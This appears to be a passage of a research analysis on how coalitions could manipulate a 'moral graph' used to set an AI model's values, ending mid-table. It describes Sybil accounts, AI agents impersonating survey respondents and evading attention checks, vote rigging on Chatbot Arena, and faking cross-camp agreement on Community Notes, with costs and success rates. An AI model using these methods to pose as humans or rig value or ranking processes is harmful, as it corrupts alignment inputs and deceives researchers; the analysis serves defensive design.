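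Berriaud and colleagues prove that a bound of this kind always exists, but their general formula is too loose to be reassuring for a small graph. With 85 cards, it guarantees that the attacker's share stays below 100% only if the copies lie within about 0.007% of the limit. In their simulations with about 30 posts, the attacker's share was far below the formula's bound and roughly proportional to the spacing between the copies.

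Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can escape the discount by placing copies just beyond the distance limit. The method also depends on how the organiser measures distance, and a language model may be able to reword a card so that its embedding moves far away while its meaning barely changes. The discount also affects honest users. In a simulated news feed, six similar posts from independent users lost weight along with the attacker's. This loss may be smaller on a moral graph, where people who agree usually share one merged card instead of adding several.

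### Sharing, confirming or clustering

An organiser could split one base share among similar cards, give a base share only to cards that several people have independently articulated, or rank clusters of similar cards before choosing a card. The table applies each remedy to the two attacks from the start of the section. It assumes that the system recognises the copies as similar, that several people have independently articulated every card except the copies, and that A and B keep their 11.18 units.

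| Remedy | T with 23 similar boosters | W after one copy of W |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.55 | 10.5 |
| Similar cards share one base share | 1.85 | 10 |
| Base share only for confirmed cards | 1 | 10.5 |
| Clusters ranked before cards | 1.85 | 20 |

*Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (Was and Skibski, 2020) describes a property that makes sharing effective against boosters. Merging two nodes with the same outgoing edges adds up their scores and leaves all other scores unchanged, as long as the merged node gets both restart weights. Cards that divide one base share therefore give T no more than a single card would. Sharing doesn't protect W, because the copy still takes half of what A and B pass on, and W also loses half of its base share.

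Confirmation increases the number of people needed for boosters, even when their wording is different enough to escape the similarity check. If each card needs five people, 23 boosters need 115 people instead of 23. The trial averaged only about six people per value, which means many honest values might also miss the threshold. Those values would lose just one unit, though, and could still rise through edges from high-scoring values. But an unconfirmed copy of W can still split its support, unless the organiser also denies edges to unconfirmed cards.

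Ranking clusters is the only one of the three that stops both attacks. The organiser treats each cluster as one node with one base share and allows at most one edge from one cluster to another. W and W′ then together hold 20 units and stay in first place. In the three-value chain, cloning C no longer makes B the winner.

Clusters create a new weakness if they inherit every edge of their members. Suppose 15 honest voters have rejected an edge from W to T. Five colluders could submit W′, a near-duplicate of W, and vote for an edge from W′ to T in a story that few others see, capturing the whole cluster's outgoing score for T. The organiser can prevent this by pooling the votes on all edges between two clusters, which here gives 5 in favour and 15 against. Pooling also eases the shortage of votes per edge.

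The organiser must then choose a card from the winning cluster for the model to follow. Choosing the oldest would reward a coalition that submitted its wording early. A direct vote would let a large group pick the wording, but this does limited harm if the cards in the cluster are similar. A loose similarity check would increase the possible harm, because a cluster could then contain both a value and the wiser one that should replace it.

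## How much do identity checks and random assignment of comparisons help?

Pooling votes across similar cards only helps if the votes come from different people. Identity checks limit how many accounts each person can get, so one person can't vote as many. Random assignment stops account holders from choosing what they vote on, so a small group can't concentrate its votes on a few edges. An organiser needs both, because the 16 real people who could vote in two false edges in the earlier example would pass identity checks, and someone with enough accounts could outvote everyone else even under random assignment.

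### Why someone has to vouch for accounts

Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network needs a central authority to keep out false identities. Without one, members can only test newcomers themselves or accept people whom other members vouch for.

An identity test has to demand a resource that can't be used for two tests at once, such as computing power. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same resources each time and pass as any number of members.

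Vouching has similar weaknesses. If ten members are enough to admit a newcomer, ten corrupt members can admit as many false identities as they like. A single attacker with no special resources can also gain extra identities unless all the members run their tests at the same time. In a network of 500 honest members, the attacker could pass ten members' tests under one name, another ten's under the next, and so on, ending up with 50 identities.

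The values interview is a weak check against one person posing as many. Each interview takes 15 minutes, so one person could complete 160 in a 40-hour week. Requiring everyone to take the interview in the same hour would stop that person, but not a program that runs 160 interviews in parallel.

Changing the voting rule is a poor substitute for making extra accounts hard to get. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, cite a result on voting when false names are free. Under standard fairness conditions, the only rules that give nobody a reason to use false names are those where one supporter is enough to approve an option or one opponent is enough to reject it. Neither kind would be useful for wisdom edges. If each extra vote has a cost, the best rule that deters false names in a choice between two options almost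 always picks the majority's choice in a large population. But the cost has to exceed what the attacker expects to gain, and a company or government might pay a lot to shape the answers of a widely used AI model.

### Recruitment panels and automated respondents

Opening a survey to anyone with the link is much riskier than recruiting through a platform such as Prolific, which the 2023 trial used. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey, launched in September 2025, for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth week, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

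Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys as an invented person, with a consistent background and a memory of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, the questions researchers use to filter out bots and careless people. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging about 1,600 respondents each, between 10 and 52 such programs could have changed which candidate was ahead. So few were enough because the race was close, and a few could also change the result for a wisdom edge on which honest voters disagree.

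It is easier for a program to pass one survey than to keep an account on a panel. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that platforms like Prolific track each account's devices and behaviour across many studies, and that Westwood didn't test whether a program could go undetected under this tracking. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

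Evidence from the panels mostly supports this objection. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first ran their detection tests on 211 people they had met in person, to measure how often real humans fail. They then ran the five best tests on seven platforms and counted the respondents who failed at least one.

| Respondents | Share failing at least one test |
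|---|---|
| Humans tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Five other platforms | 8.6–19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

The Prolific figure comes from only 200 respondents and does not differ significantly from the human one. Some failures on every platform may also come from people who looked up answers or pasted text.

A larger comparison funded by Prolific, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), had a similar result. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't released its detection tool. Zhang and colleagues used their own tests, so their low figure for Prolific doesn't depend on that tool.

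### Would cost deter an attacker?

Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build programs that could beat their tests. The tests caught all six programs whose designers hadn't seen the survey. They never caught a seventh program, whose designer knew every test and could practise on the survey. That program took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run, compared with a payment of $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a program could not earn money.

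That is reassuring about fraudsters who take surveys for the payment, but someone who wants to change an AI model's values doesn't need to profit. If 475 honest people take part, 317 false accounts would make up 40% of the participants. At $6.23 each, running them would cost about $2,000. A values interview is longer than that survey, so the true cost might be two or three times as high, but an organised group could still easily afford it. Obtaining 317 verified accounts would probably be harder than paying to run them.

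The cost of running survey-taking programs is also falling. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them in January and February 2026. Three used freely available models on the researchers' own computer, so each survey cost only the electricity. These three did about as well as the commercial ones, and stronger models have come out since.

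No single check caught all nine programs. Written answers separated them best from humans, but *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors do little better than chance when a program imitates a whole respondent. Both results can be true because Rilla and colleagues measured the average difference between each program's answers and human answers, and even a clear average difference may not be enough to identify one account. Wang and colleagues got better results by combining several traces of respondents' behavior, though a program can hide any single trace if its user tells it to.

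An organiser therefore has a reason to keep the identity tests secret. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, attackers were always caught when they didn't know the tests and never caught when they did. An organiser could publish the cards, votes and ranking rule for auditors while changing the tests from round to round.

### Real people with AI answers

An identity check can prove that an account belongs to a real person, but not that the person wrote the answers. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their records of 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those submissions.

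The rate is probably higher for tasks like the values interview, which asks for a lot of writing. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk were AI-assisted. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. People also copy and paste for other reasons, so 45% is only an upper limit on AI use by copy and paste.

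Platforms do little to discourage participants from using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 in which the instructions clearly banned AI. About half of the submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not examine. Votes on wisdom stories are also fixed answers, so a detector that checks only the interview would miss a participant who used a program to vote.

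### Proof of personhood

A proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a living person who holds no other account in the same system. The issuer might check a passport, scan a face or meet the person. It doesn't have to tell the organiser the person's name. In Douceur's terms, the issuer is the central authority.

According to an open letter by its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, Prolific already uses identity checks like those of a bank and over 50 screening checks, and since February 2026 it has also used a tool that looks for non-human behaviour throughout a study. Bradley says the tool was 100% accurate in internal tests, but the company has an obvious interest in that claim.

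An identity check at enrolment doesn't stop people from handing over their accounts later. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a worldwide trade in survey-taking, in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker numbers on Facebook. An organiser could repeat the check just before the vote, which would make a bought account less useful but wouldn't stop the real owner from voting as someone else instructs.

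The organiser can also choose whom to invite. Westwood considers polls most exposed when anyone can enrol, and probably immune when the pollster draws addresses or phone numbers at random. An attacker's 300 volunteers are no use if the organiser never invites them. A moral graph open to volunteers worldwide would lack this protection.

### Detecting false accounts from friendships

Another approach uses the pattern of friendships to find false accounts. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues developed SybilRank in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* and tried it on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with about 11 million users. SybilRank gives trust to a few accounts that staff have checked and passes it along friendships for a small number of steps. False accounts usually have few friends among real users, so little trust reaches them before the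 process stops. The method divides each account's trust by its number of friends so that false accounts can't gain by befriending one another.

Tuenti had 14 full-time employees checking accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of those accounts were fake. Among the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest, about 90% were fake. Cao and colleagues estimated that finding 180,000 fake accounts would take staff about 570 hours with SybilRank and 10,300 hours with user reports. Further up the ranking, the share of fakes fell to about 50% and then 10%, partly because some fake accounts had befriended many real users.

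That weakness is hard to remove. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, in *SoK*, simulated an attack on a Facebook network of 63,392 people by adding a copy of the network made up of false accounts. When real users accepted 1% of the attacker's friend requests, the connection between the two halves was noticeably thin. At 10%, a standard measure of such thin connections returned to its original value, so it no longer revealed the attack. They also found that real social networks consist of loosely connected communities, so honest people in a small community can look like false accounts. They recommend the more modest aim of listing only the accounts that are well connected to a chosen trusted person.

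A moral graph doesn't record friendships between participants. An organiser could build a network of friendships by letting participants invite one another, but this would favour people with well-connected friends. Applying SybilRank to the values instead would not work, because honest voters who like a coalition's card may connect it to the rest of the graph.

### What random assignment does to a coalition's votes

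Suppose 25 of the trial's 500 participants belong to a coalition. With three stories each, they have 75 votes, and each of the 100 edges gets 15 votes in total. The trial's matching of stories to cards partly allowed participants to steer their votes. If the coalition can steer its votes perfectly, it can cast all 15 votes on each of five edges, or eight votes on each of nine edges, which is a majority even if every honest voter disagrees.

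If the organiser assigns stories at random, the coalition gets an average of only 0.75 votes per edge. When a share $p$ of the participants are colluders, their chance of casting at least 8 of the 15 votes on a given edge is

$$P(X \ge 8) = \sum_{j=8}^{15} \binom{15}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{15-j}$$

For 25 colluders, $p$ is 0.05 and the chance is about 2 in 10 million. The formula treats each vote as a separate draw, but nobody votes twice on the same edge, so the true chance is smaller.

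Blocking takes fewer votes under the trial report's stricter rule. If the threshold is a quarter, 4 votes out of 15 are enough.

| Coalition | Majorities if it steers its votes | Random: chance of a majority on a given edge | Random: chance of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 people (5%) | 9 edges | 2 in 10 million | 0.5% |
| 100 people (20%) | 37 edges | 0.4% | 35% |
| 200 people (40%) | 75 edges | 21% | 91% |

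Random assignment almost completely stops a small coalition. A coalition of 20% can't reliably create false edges, but it can block about a third of the graph, and a coalition of 40% can block nearly every edge. The organiser could prevent this by removing the stricter rule, but would then accept edges that many honest people think are backwards.

More votes per edge help against a coalition whose share of participants is below the share of votes it needs. With 45 votes per edge, the 40% coalition's chance of a majority falls from 21% to about 9%, and the 20% coalition's chance of blocking an edge falls from 35% to 17%. But the 40% coalition's already high chance of blocking rises, because its expected share of the votes is above a quarter. With only seven votes per edge, which may be closer to the trial's figure for a single context, the smallest coalition's chance of a majority rises to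 about 2 in 10,000.

### Where the coalition can still choose

Participants in the trial chose their own scenario. If a third of them choose the abortion scenario, including all 25 colluders, the coalition makes up 15% of that group instead of 5%. Even if the organiser assigns stories at random within the scenario, the coalition's chance of a majority on a given edge rises roughly 3,000-fold, to about 6 in 10,000, and its chance of blocking an edge rises from 0.5% to 18%. The organiser would therefore have to assign scenarios at random too, or at least the ones in which people vote.

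Colluders might also quit when they don't like the stories they are assigned and start again under another account. A session that shows three of the 100 edges at random will include a particular edge 3% of the time, so getting eight votes onto that edge would take about 267 sessions. Limiting each verified person to one session prevents this. The organiser should also show that the draw was fair, because otherwise it could steer the votes itself. For example, it could commit in advance to a method that uses a public lottery result.

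The figure of 2 in 10 million assumes that every honest voter rejects the edge. If 40% of them see a gain in wisdom, the edge has a 21% chance of winning a majority without any coalition. A 5% coalition that always votes yes raises this to 29%. In a graph with many contested edges, the coalition could cause some errors, but it could not choose where, because its members do not choose which edges they vote on.

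### Experiments on rigged leaderboards

The experiments closest to an attack on randomly assigned comparisons concern the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, now called LMArena. The site picks the two models a user compares and hides their names, so the user can't choose to vote on a particular model.

Random pairing works well against an attacker who votes dishonestly only when a favoured model appears. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that moving the lowest-ranked model it considered up four places takes 381 such votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model up four places takes 3,127. The attacker has to go through far more comparisons to cast that many votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) notes that with over 190 models, a given one appears in only about 1% of comparisons.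 It estimates that gaining a single place this way takes over 10,000 comparisons, so limits on daily voting could prevent it.

Min and colleagues then found a much more efficient attack, which uses every comparison. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models also slightly changes the position of the model the attacker favours. In simulations with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, hundreds of dishonest votes were enough to improve a model's rank. In one test, the attack raised a model by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it by one. They tried several defences and concluded that the site still needed stronger ones.

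Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of attack in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using over 100,000 votes covering 55 models. Dishonest voting raised models by up to 20 places, and a gain of two or three places required fewer than 2% of the votes to be dishonest. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen rival raised models by up to 15 places. Attackers could also ask questions in a language that their model handled especially well. Combining the three attacks moved a model by up to 45 places. Hiding the models' names gave limited protection, because the researchers could often recognise a model from its answers.

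Fleisig and colleagues trace these weaknesses to the scoring method, which in effect works like the Borda count and so is also vulnerable to clones. They propose safeguards against each attack. Both studies simulated attacks on past data, so they don't show how well the site's own monitoring would catch a live attacker.

Random assignment should protect a moral graph better than it protects the leaderboard. Every vote on the leaderboard changes the scores a little, so scattered votes add up. On a moral graph, margins don't count, so a scattered vote usually changes nothing. Weighting edges by their margins, as a flow rule might, would remove part of this advantage.

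A moral graph is easier to attack in other ways. Colluders can read the cards, so they don't have to guess which values they are comparing. Choosing a favourable question on the leaderboard is much like choosing a scenario in the trial, which is another reason to assign scenarios at random.

### Barring people from judging their own value

Random assignment will sometimes give people a story about their own card. Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem called impartial selection. A group has to choose one of its members for a prize, and the rule must ensure that nobody's vote affects their own chance of winning. Members then have no selfish reason to vote dishonestly.

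Holzman and Moulin (2013) proved that when each member of a group nominates one other, no impartial rule can both guarantee the prize to someone whom everybody else nominates and deny it to someone whom nobody nominates. Alon and colleagues (2011) proved that when members can approve any number of others, no impartial rule without randomness can guarantee that the winner has at least some fixed fraction of the votes received by the most popular member.

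Randomness helps considerably. In one method that Alon and colleagues analysed, the organiser splits the members at random into two groups. Members of one group vote, and the prize goes to whoever in the other group gets the most of their votes. The most popular member has a one-in-two chance of being eligible and, if eligible, keeps half of their votes on average. The winner therefore has, on average, at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular member would get if everyone voted.

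The simplest version for a moral graph bars people from judging comparisons that involve their own value. This would hinder the coalition described earlier, which sincerely holds a value and votes down every edge leading away from it. To vote on those edges, its members would have to describe some other value in the interview.

Barring people from voting on comparisons that involve their own values would remove few votes. About 485 people shared 85 cards in the trial, so an average comparison involves the values of about 11 people, or just over 2% of the participants. But those 11 may know the most about the comparison. Someone who has lived by "Inspiring Discipline" is well placed to judge whether "Igniting Curiosity" improves on it, and the method is meant to draw on that kind of experience. An organiser could keep the barred participants' judgements as comments for other voters to read,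 though a coalition could use such comments to campaign.

The bar also doesn't make the ranking fully impartial, because someone who holds T can still help it by blocking an edge that supports its rival W. To prevent this, the organiser could have people describe a value in one scenario and vote only in another. If no edges connect the two scenarios, nobody's votes can affect the standing of their own card. But this would lose more expertise than the bar does. The people behind the 60 interviews that mentioned having or considering an abortion would vote on parenting or the January 6th riot, and others would judge the values in the abortion scenario.

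Even then, impartiality only removes a person's motive to help their own card. Two colluders in different scenarios can still vote for each other's cards.

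## Can a rule discount a coordinated bloc without penalising honest agreement?

Verified people who coordinate can cast the same votes as people who sincerely agree. A rule that uses only those votes must give both groups the same result. To discount a bloc, an organiser needs more information, such as how people voted elsewhere or which political camp they belong to. Every rule that uses this information also discounts some honest groups that look like a bloc.

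### The same votes for different reasons

Suppose ten people vote that value T is wiser than value W. They may each have found the story convincing, or they may have agreed on their answers in a group chat. A rule that rejects the edge when they coordinated would also reject it when they were sincere.

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) uses this argument to prove how many hostile voters a ranking can withstand. In its model, each item $i$ has a hidden weight $w_i$, and voters compare pairs of items. An honest voter prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model behind Chatbot Arena. Hostile voters know the weights, the honest votes and the ranking method, and can vote as they like.

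If half the voters are hostile, the honest half could vote according to weights that put X far above Y while the hostile half imitates honest voters whose weights put Y far above X. The votes would follow the same pattern if the two halves swapped roles, so no method can distinguish the two cases, and an answer close to the truth in one is far from it in the other. Datar and colleagues conclude that once half the voters are hostile, no method can be accurate more than half the time for every possible set of weights.

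With fewer hostile voters, a ranking can side with the majority, but a majority can be wrong or cruel. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an example in *Eigenmorality* (2014). He defines a moral person as someone who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. The definition is circular, but the mathematics behind PageRank can resolve the circularity. Everyone starts with the same credit. In each round, a person's new credit is the total credit of the people they cooperate with, and the rounds continue until the proportions settle. The final scores form the principal eigenvector of the table of who cooperates with whom.

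Aaronson imagines a society in which 98% of people are kind to one another and cruel to the other 2%, who are kind only among themselves. With 100 people, each member of the majority has 97 units of credit after one round and 9,409 after two, while each member of the minority still has 1. If cruelty counts as minus one instead of zero, the minority's scores become negative. Under either scoring method, the majority is rated almost perfectly good and the minority almost perfectly evil.

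The same table could describe 98 honest traders who refuse to deal with two fraudsters, and the scores would then seem fair. Because the scores depend only on who cooperates with whom, persecution and justified caution can produce the same scores.

PageRank wouldn't give the larger group this runaway advantage, because each node divides a fixed amount of score among its outgoing edges. If people were nodes and cooperation were an edge, all 100 people would have the same score. On a moral graph, the larger group gains its advantage earlier, in the votes that decide which edges to accept.

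### Removing voters who look hostile

Datar and colleagues also designed a method that tolerates any share of hostile voters below one half, as long as enough people vote on each pair. For each item, a group of voters compares it with all the items paired with it. For every way of counting some of these comparisons as positive and the rest as negative, the method adds up each voter's answers and finds the median total. If too many voters have totals far from the median under the same way of counting, the method discards those voters' votes on that item. It then ranks the items by a random walk that tends to move towards the ones voters preferred.

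The simulations used 200 items, with 100 votes on each compared pair. Without the filter, the ranking had almost no correlation with the true order when about 30% of voters reversed their votes. A faster version of the filter roughly halved the error under the attack that harmed it most. But these tests required looser settings than those in the proof, which would have removed nobody unless there were more than $10^{21}$ items.

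The method would also require more work from participants than the 2023 trial did, since each voter has to judge one value against all its neighbours. More seriously, the proof assumes that honest voters all follow the same hidden weights and differ only by chance. The method can tolerate nearly half the voters being hostile only because of this assumption. A religious minority that consistently ranks values differently would look like a hostile group, and the filter could remove its votes.

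### Capping what each person can change

An organiser can avoid judging who is hostile by limiting how much any one voter can change the result. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach for settings where each voter scores only a few of many options. Its rule guarantees that removing one voter changes an option's score by at most a chosen amount $L$, so $F$ hostile voters can change it by at most $F \times L$.

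The guarantee holds whatever share of the voters is hostile. With $L = 0.05$, ten hostile voters can move a score by at most 0.5, whether they vote alongside five honest people or five thousand. An ordinary median doesn't offer this protection, because a single hostile voter decides the score of an option that nobody else has rated.

The central step is a modified median. If voter $n$ gives the score $\theta_n$, the result is the value of $z$ that minimises

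$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

The sum pulls the result towards each voter's score with equal force, and the squared term pulls it towards zero. If $L$ is 0.05 and ten people all give a score of 1, the result is only 0.5. It takes twenty people giving that score to reach 1. A smaller $L$ therefore protects better against hostile voters, but more honest people must agree before their view has its full effect.

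In simulations with 150 voters and 300 options, Allouah and colleagues found that a cap of 0.1 clearly improved the result when some voters were hostile and made it only slightly worse when none were. Their full method also adjusts for differences in how people use the rating scale. They prove that it can recover a preference that all voters share, but they suspect that no capped method can always recover one shared only by a majority.

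A cap limits a bloc's influence but doesn't discount coordination itself, because ten colluders have the same influence as ten sincere people. The cap would lose much of its effect on a moral graph that either accepts an edge in full or rejects it. In the earlier example, a single vote could decide whether the graph accepts the edge from the leader W to the target T, and that edge carries 17 units of score. To preserve the cap's effect, the organiser could have the walker follow an edge less often when its capped score is low. If the edge from W to T had a capped score of 0.1, the walker would follow it a tenth as often as usual, and T would receive 1.7 units.

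### How bridging works

Bridging reduces the weight of agreement within one camp. The best-known example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

A volunteer $u$ rates a note $n$ as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm predicts each rating as

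$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ measures how generous the volunteer is, and $i_n$ measures how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms. The last term covers viewpoint, where $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the volunteer and the note on a single scale. On X, this scale mostly corresponds to political orientation. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all past ratings, with a penalty for large values, so nobody has to declare a position. The note can appear publicly if $i_n$ is above 0.40.

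*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains the calculation as fitting a straight line. If the volunteers' positions are already known, the algorithm plots their ratings of a note against those positions and draws the line of best fit. The slope is the note's viewpoint, and the line's height at the middle of the scale is the note's helpfulness. If the left rates a note 1 and the right rates it 0, the line is steep, and that height is half what it would be if both sides rated the note 1. Adding more volunteers on the left who rate the note 1 barely raises it.

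The Community Notes algorithm discounts a one-sided coalition, but it also discounts a one-sided group of honest people. It can also miss agreement across camps when ratings are sparse. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the open-source algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. When every rater was honest and rated every note, the algorithm left only 1.3% of helpful notes unpublished. When ratings were as sparse as on X, it left more than 40% unpublished in most tests, even though there were no hostile raters.

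### How a coalition can pose as several camps

The algorithm infers each account's position from its past ratings, so a coalition can choose which positions its accounts appear to hold. Selvam and colleagues describe an attack in which some accounts first rate old notes as a left-wing volunteer would, and others as a right-wing or centrist volunteer would. The accounts then all rate the target note helpful, and the algorithm counts this as agreement across the political divide.

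To plan those early ratings, an attacker needs to know each note's viewpoint and helpfulness. Selvam and colleagues trained a small model to predict both from a note's text. In their simulation, 100 accounts rated 100 notes each and ended up spread across most of the range that real volunteers occupy, from −0.4 to 0.4. The researchers then used X's data from January 2025 to calculate how many extra ratings would lift real notes above 0.40. The table shows the share of notes that fewer than ten extra ratings could lift.

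| Notes with a helpfulness score | Positions from −0.4 to 0.4 | Positions from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all unpublished notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Notes near the threshold were therefore quite vulnerable to manipulation, while very poor notes were safe. The researchers estimate that manipulating one note with ten ratings would cost about $30, nearly all of it for ten phone plans that satisfy X's account checks. They found that a "not helpful" rating from an extreme position can sometimes raise a note's score, because it tilts the line.

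The calculation covers only the core algorithm, and it assumes that nobody else rates the note after the attack. X has other safeguards, including one that looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. Another requires "helpful" ratings from both sides of the scale, but this does little to stop an attacker who already has accounts on both sides.

Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, and X adopted a further defence because of the study. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X requested, and withholds the note if the new score differs too much from the original. This works like random assignment, because attackers can't choose which notes X will ask them about. If X asked only 1% of volunteers about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.

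Bridging is also vulnerable to coalitions that want to suppress something. In simulations, Truong and colleagues added coordinated raters who marked helpful notes as unhelpful if the notes leaned one way. When these raters reached about 20% of the total, none of the targeted notes were published, but the other notes were unaffected. When the simulated raters were more polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% coordinated raters could suppress at least 90% of the targeted notes.

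The algorithm has a filter that removes raters who agree with its final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. The filter fails once the hostile group is large enough to change those decisions, because the group's members then appear reliable. The filter can also remove an honest minority that often disagrees with the final decisions.

### Does a moral graph already bridge?

The Meaning Alignment Institute says it left bridging out of its trial because edges that many people oppose never enter the moral graph. It describes the graph as "a bridging result, but without any bridging math".

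The argument is reasonable if both parties are well represented among the voters on each edge. With equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats voting, an edge that hardly anyone opposes can't have the support of only one party. But participants in the trial saw stories close to their own cards, so the voters on some edges may have come mostly from one party.

Suppose an edge gets 15 votes. The 12 voters from the larger camp see a gain in wisdom, and the three from the smaller camp see a loss. The edge has 80% support and an entropy of 0.72 bits, lower than in either earlier example of honest votes. It would also pass the opposition test if the institute's unpublished threshold were a quarter, even though nobody in the smaller camp supports it. A coalition can deliberately create this situation by arranging to see the same stories.

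Bridging could catch such an edge, but it wouldn't help against a coalition that blocks edges, because requiring agreement across camps would give each camp another way to block them. Bridging would therefore be most useful against false edges that a single camp votes in.

The organiser would also need to know who belongs to which camp. Trial participants judged only three stories each, far too few to infer a position from their votes, whereas Truong and colleagues' simulated raters each had at least ten ratings. An organiser could instead use the political affiliation that participants gave the recruitment platform before the study, which would be harder for a coalition to fake at short notice. But political parties might not be the relevant camps for a question about parenting.

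### Discounting votes that move together

Another approach looks for people who often vote the same way, without sorting them into camps. The idea has received attention in quadratic funding, a method for dividing matching money among public projects. If person $i$ gives $c_i$, the project receives

$$\left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2 = \sum_i c_i + \sum_{i \ne j} \sqrt{c_i c_j}$$

Under quadratic funding, a project with one donor who gives $10 receives $10, but a project with ten donors who give $1 each receives $100. The extra $90 is matching money, which the formula adds for every pair of donors. Friends can exploit this by funding one another's projects. A correlation discount reduces the match for pairs who often support the same projects. If it halved the match for every pair, the ten donors would attract $45 instead of $90.

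On a moral graph, an organiser could apply the same idea by counting effective votes. If $n$ people vote alike on an edge and the average correlation between their votes elsewhere is $\rho$, survey statisticians' formula for clustered samples gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The correlations in this table are invented to show the effect on groups of ten.

| Ten people who vote for the same edge | Correlation | Effective votes |
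|---|---|---|
| Colluders who copy one another everywhere | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Members of a close-knit religious community | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| People with no connection | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Colluders who agree only where it matters | 0.1 | 5.3 |

The discount works well against careless colluders, but it reduces the religious community's votes almost as much. Its members agree because they have similar lives and beliefs, and nobody has told them how to vote. A dispersed majority of the same size keeps more than three times as many effective votes. Careful colluders can escape the discount by voting at random on edges they don't care about, which honest members of the community have no reason to do.

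Correlations are also hard to measure when everyone votes on only a few edges. If the organiser draws three of 100 edges at random for each participant, two participants have about a 9% chance of sharing at least one. Random assignment therefore makes a bloc harder to detect, but also less effective. The organiser could give everyone the same set of stories to measure how closely their votes agree, but colluders could deliberately disagree on those.

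X's safeguard against accounts that rate notes together works better the more often the same accounts are used. It might not catch a coalition that wants to change one edge in a moral graph, because that coalition needs to vote together only once.

### Scoring by the weakest signal

An organiser can also score participants on several signals and count only the lowest score. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* proposes this for ranking researchers, with signals that include how much recognition their papers receive and what share of it comes from outside their community. A group that praises its own members raises its recognition but lowers the outside share, so it gains less when only the minimum counts. Min-PPR likewise takes the minimum across several trusted seeds.

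The paper proves a theorem about such rules, assuming that each unit of manipulation always has the same effect and the same cost. If some mix of manipulations raises every signal by more than it costs, the attacker's gain grows without limit. Otherwise, the attacker can gain no more than the difference between their strongest and weakest honest signals.

Suppose a value has a total support score of 20 and a cross-camp support score of 60. Each unit of campaigning within one camp costs nothing, adds 3 to total support and subtracts 1 from cross-camp support. After ten units, both scores are 50, so the minimum has risen by 30, which is within the theorem's limit of 40. Further campaigning lowers the minimum. If both scores had started at 50, any campaigning would have lowered the minimum but raised the average of the two scores.

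Simulations with artificial data compared the minimum with two kinds of average. The table shows how far, in percentage points of rank, an attack moved a newcomer who had written one strong paper. The figures don't deduct the cost of the attack.

| Attack | Minimum | Geometric mean | Ordinary mean |
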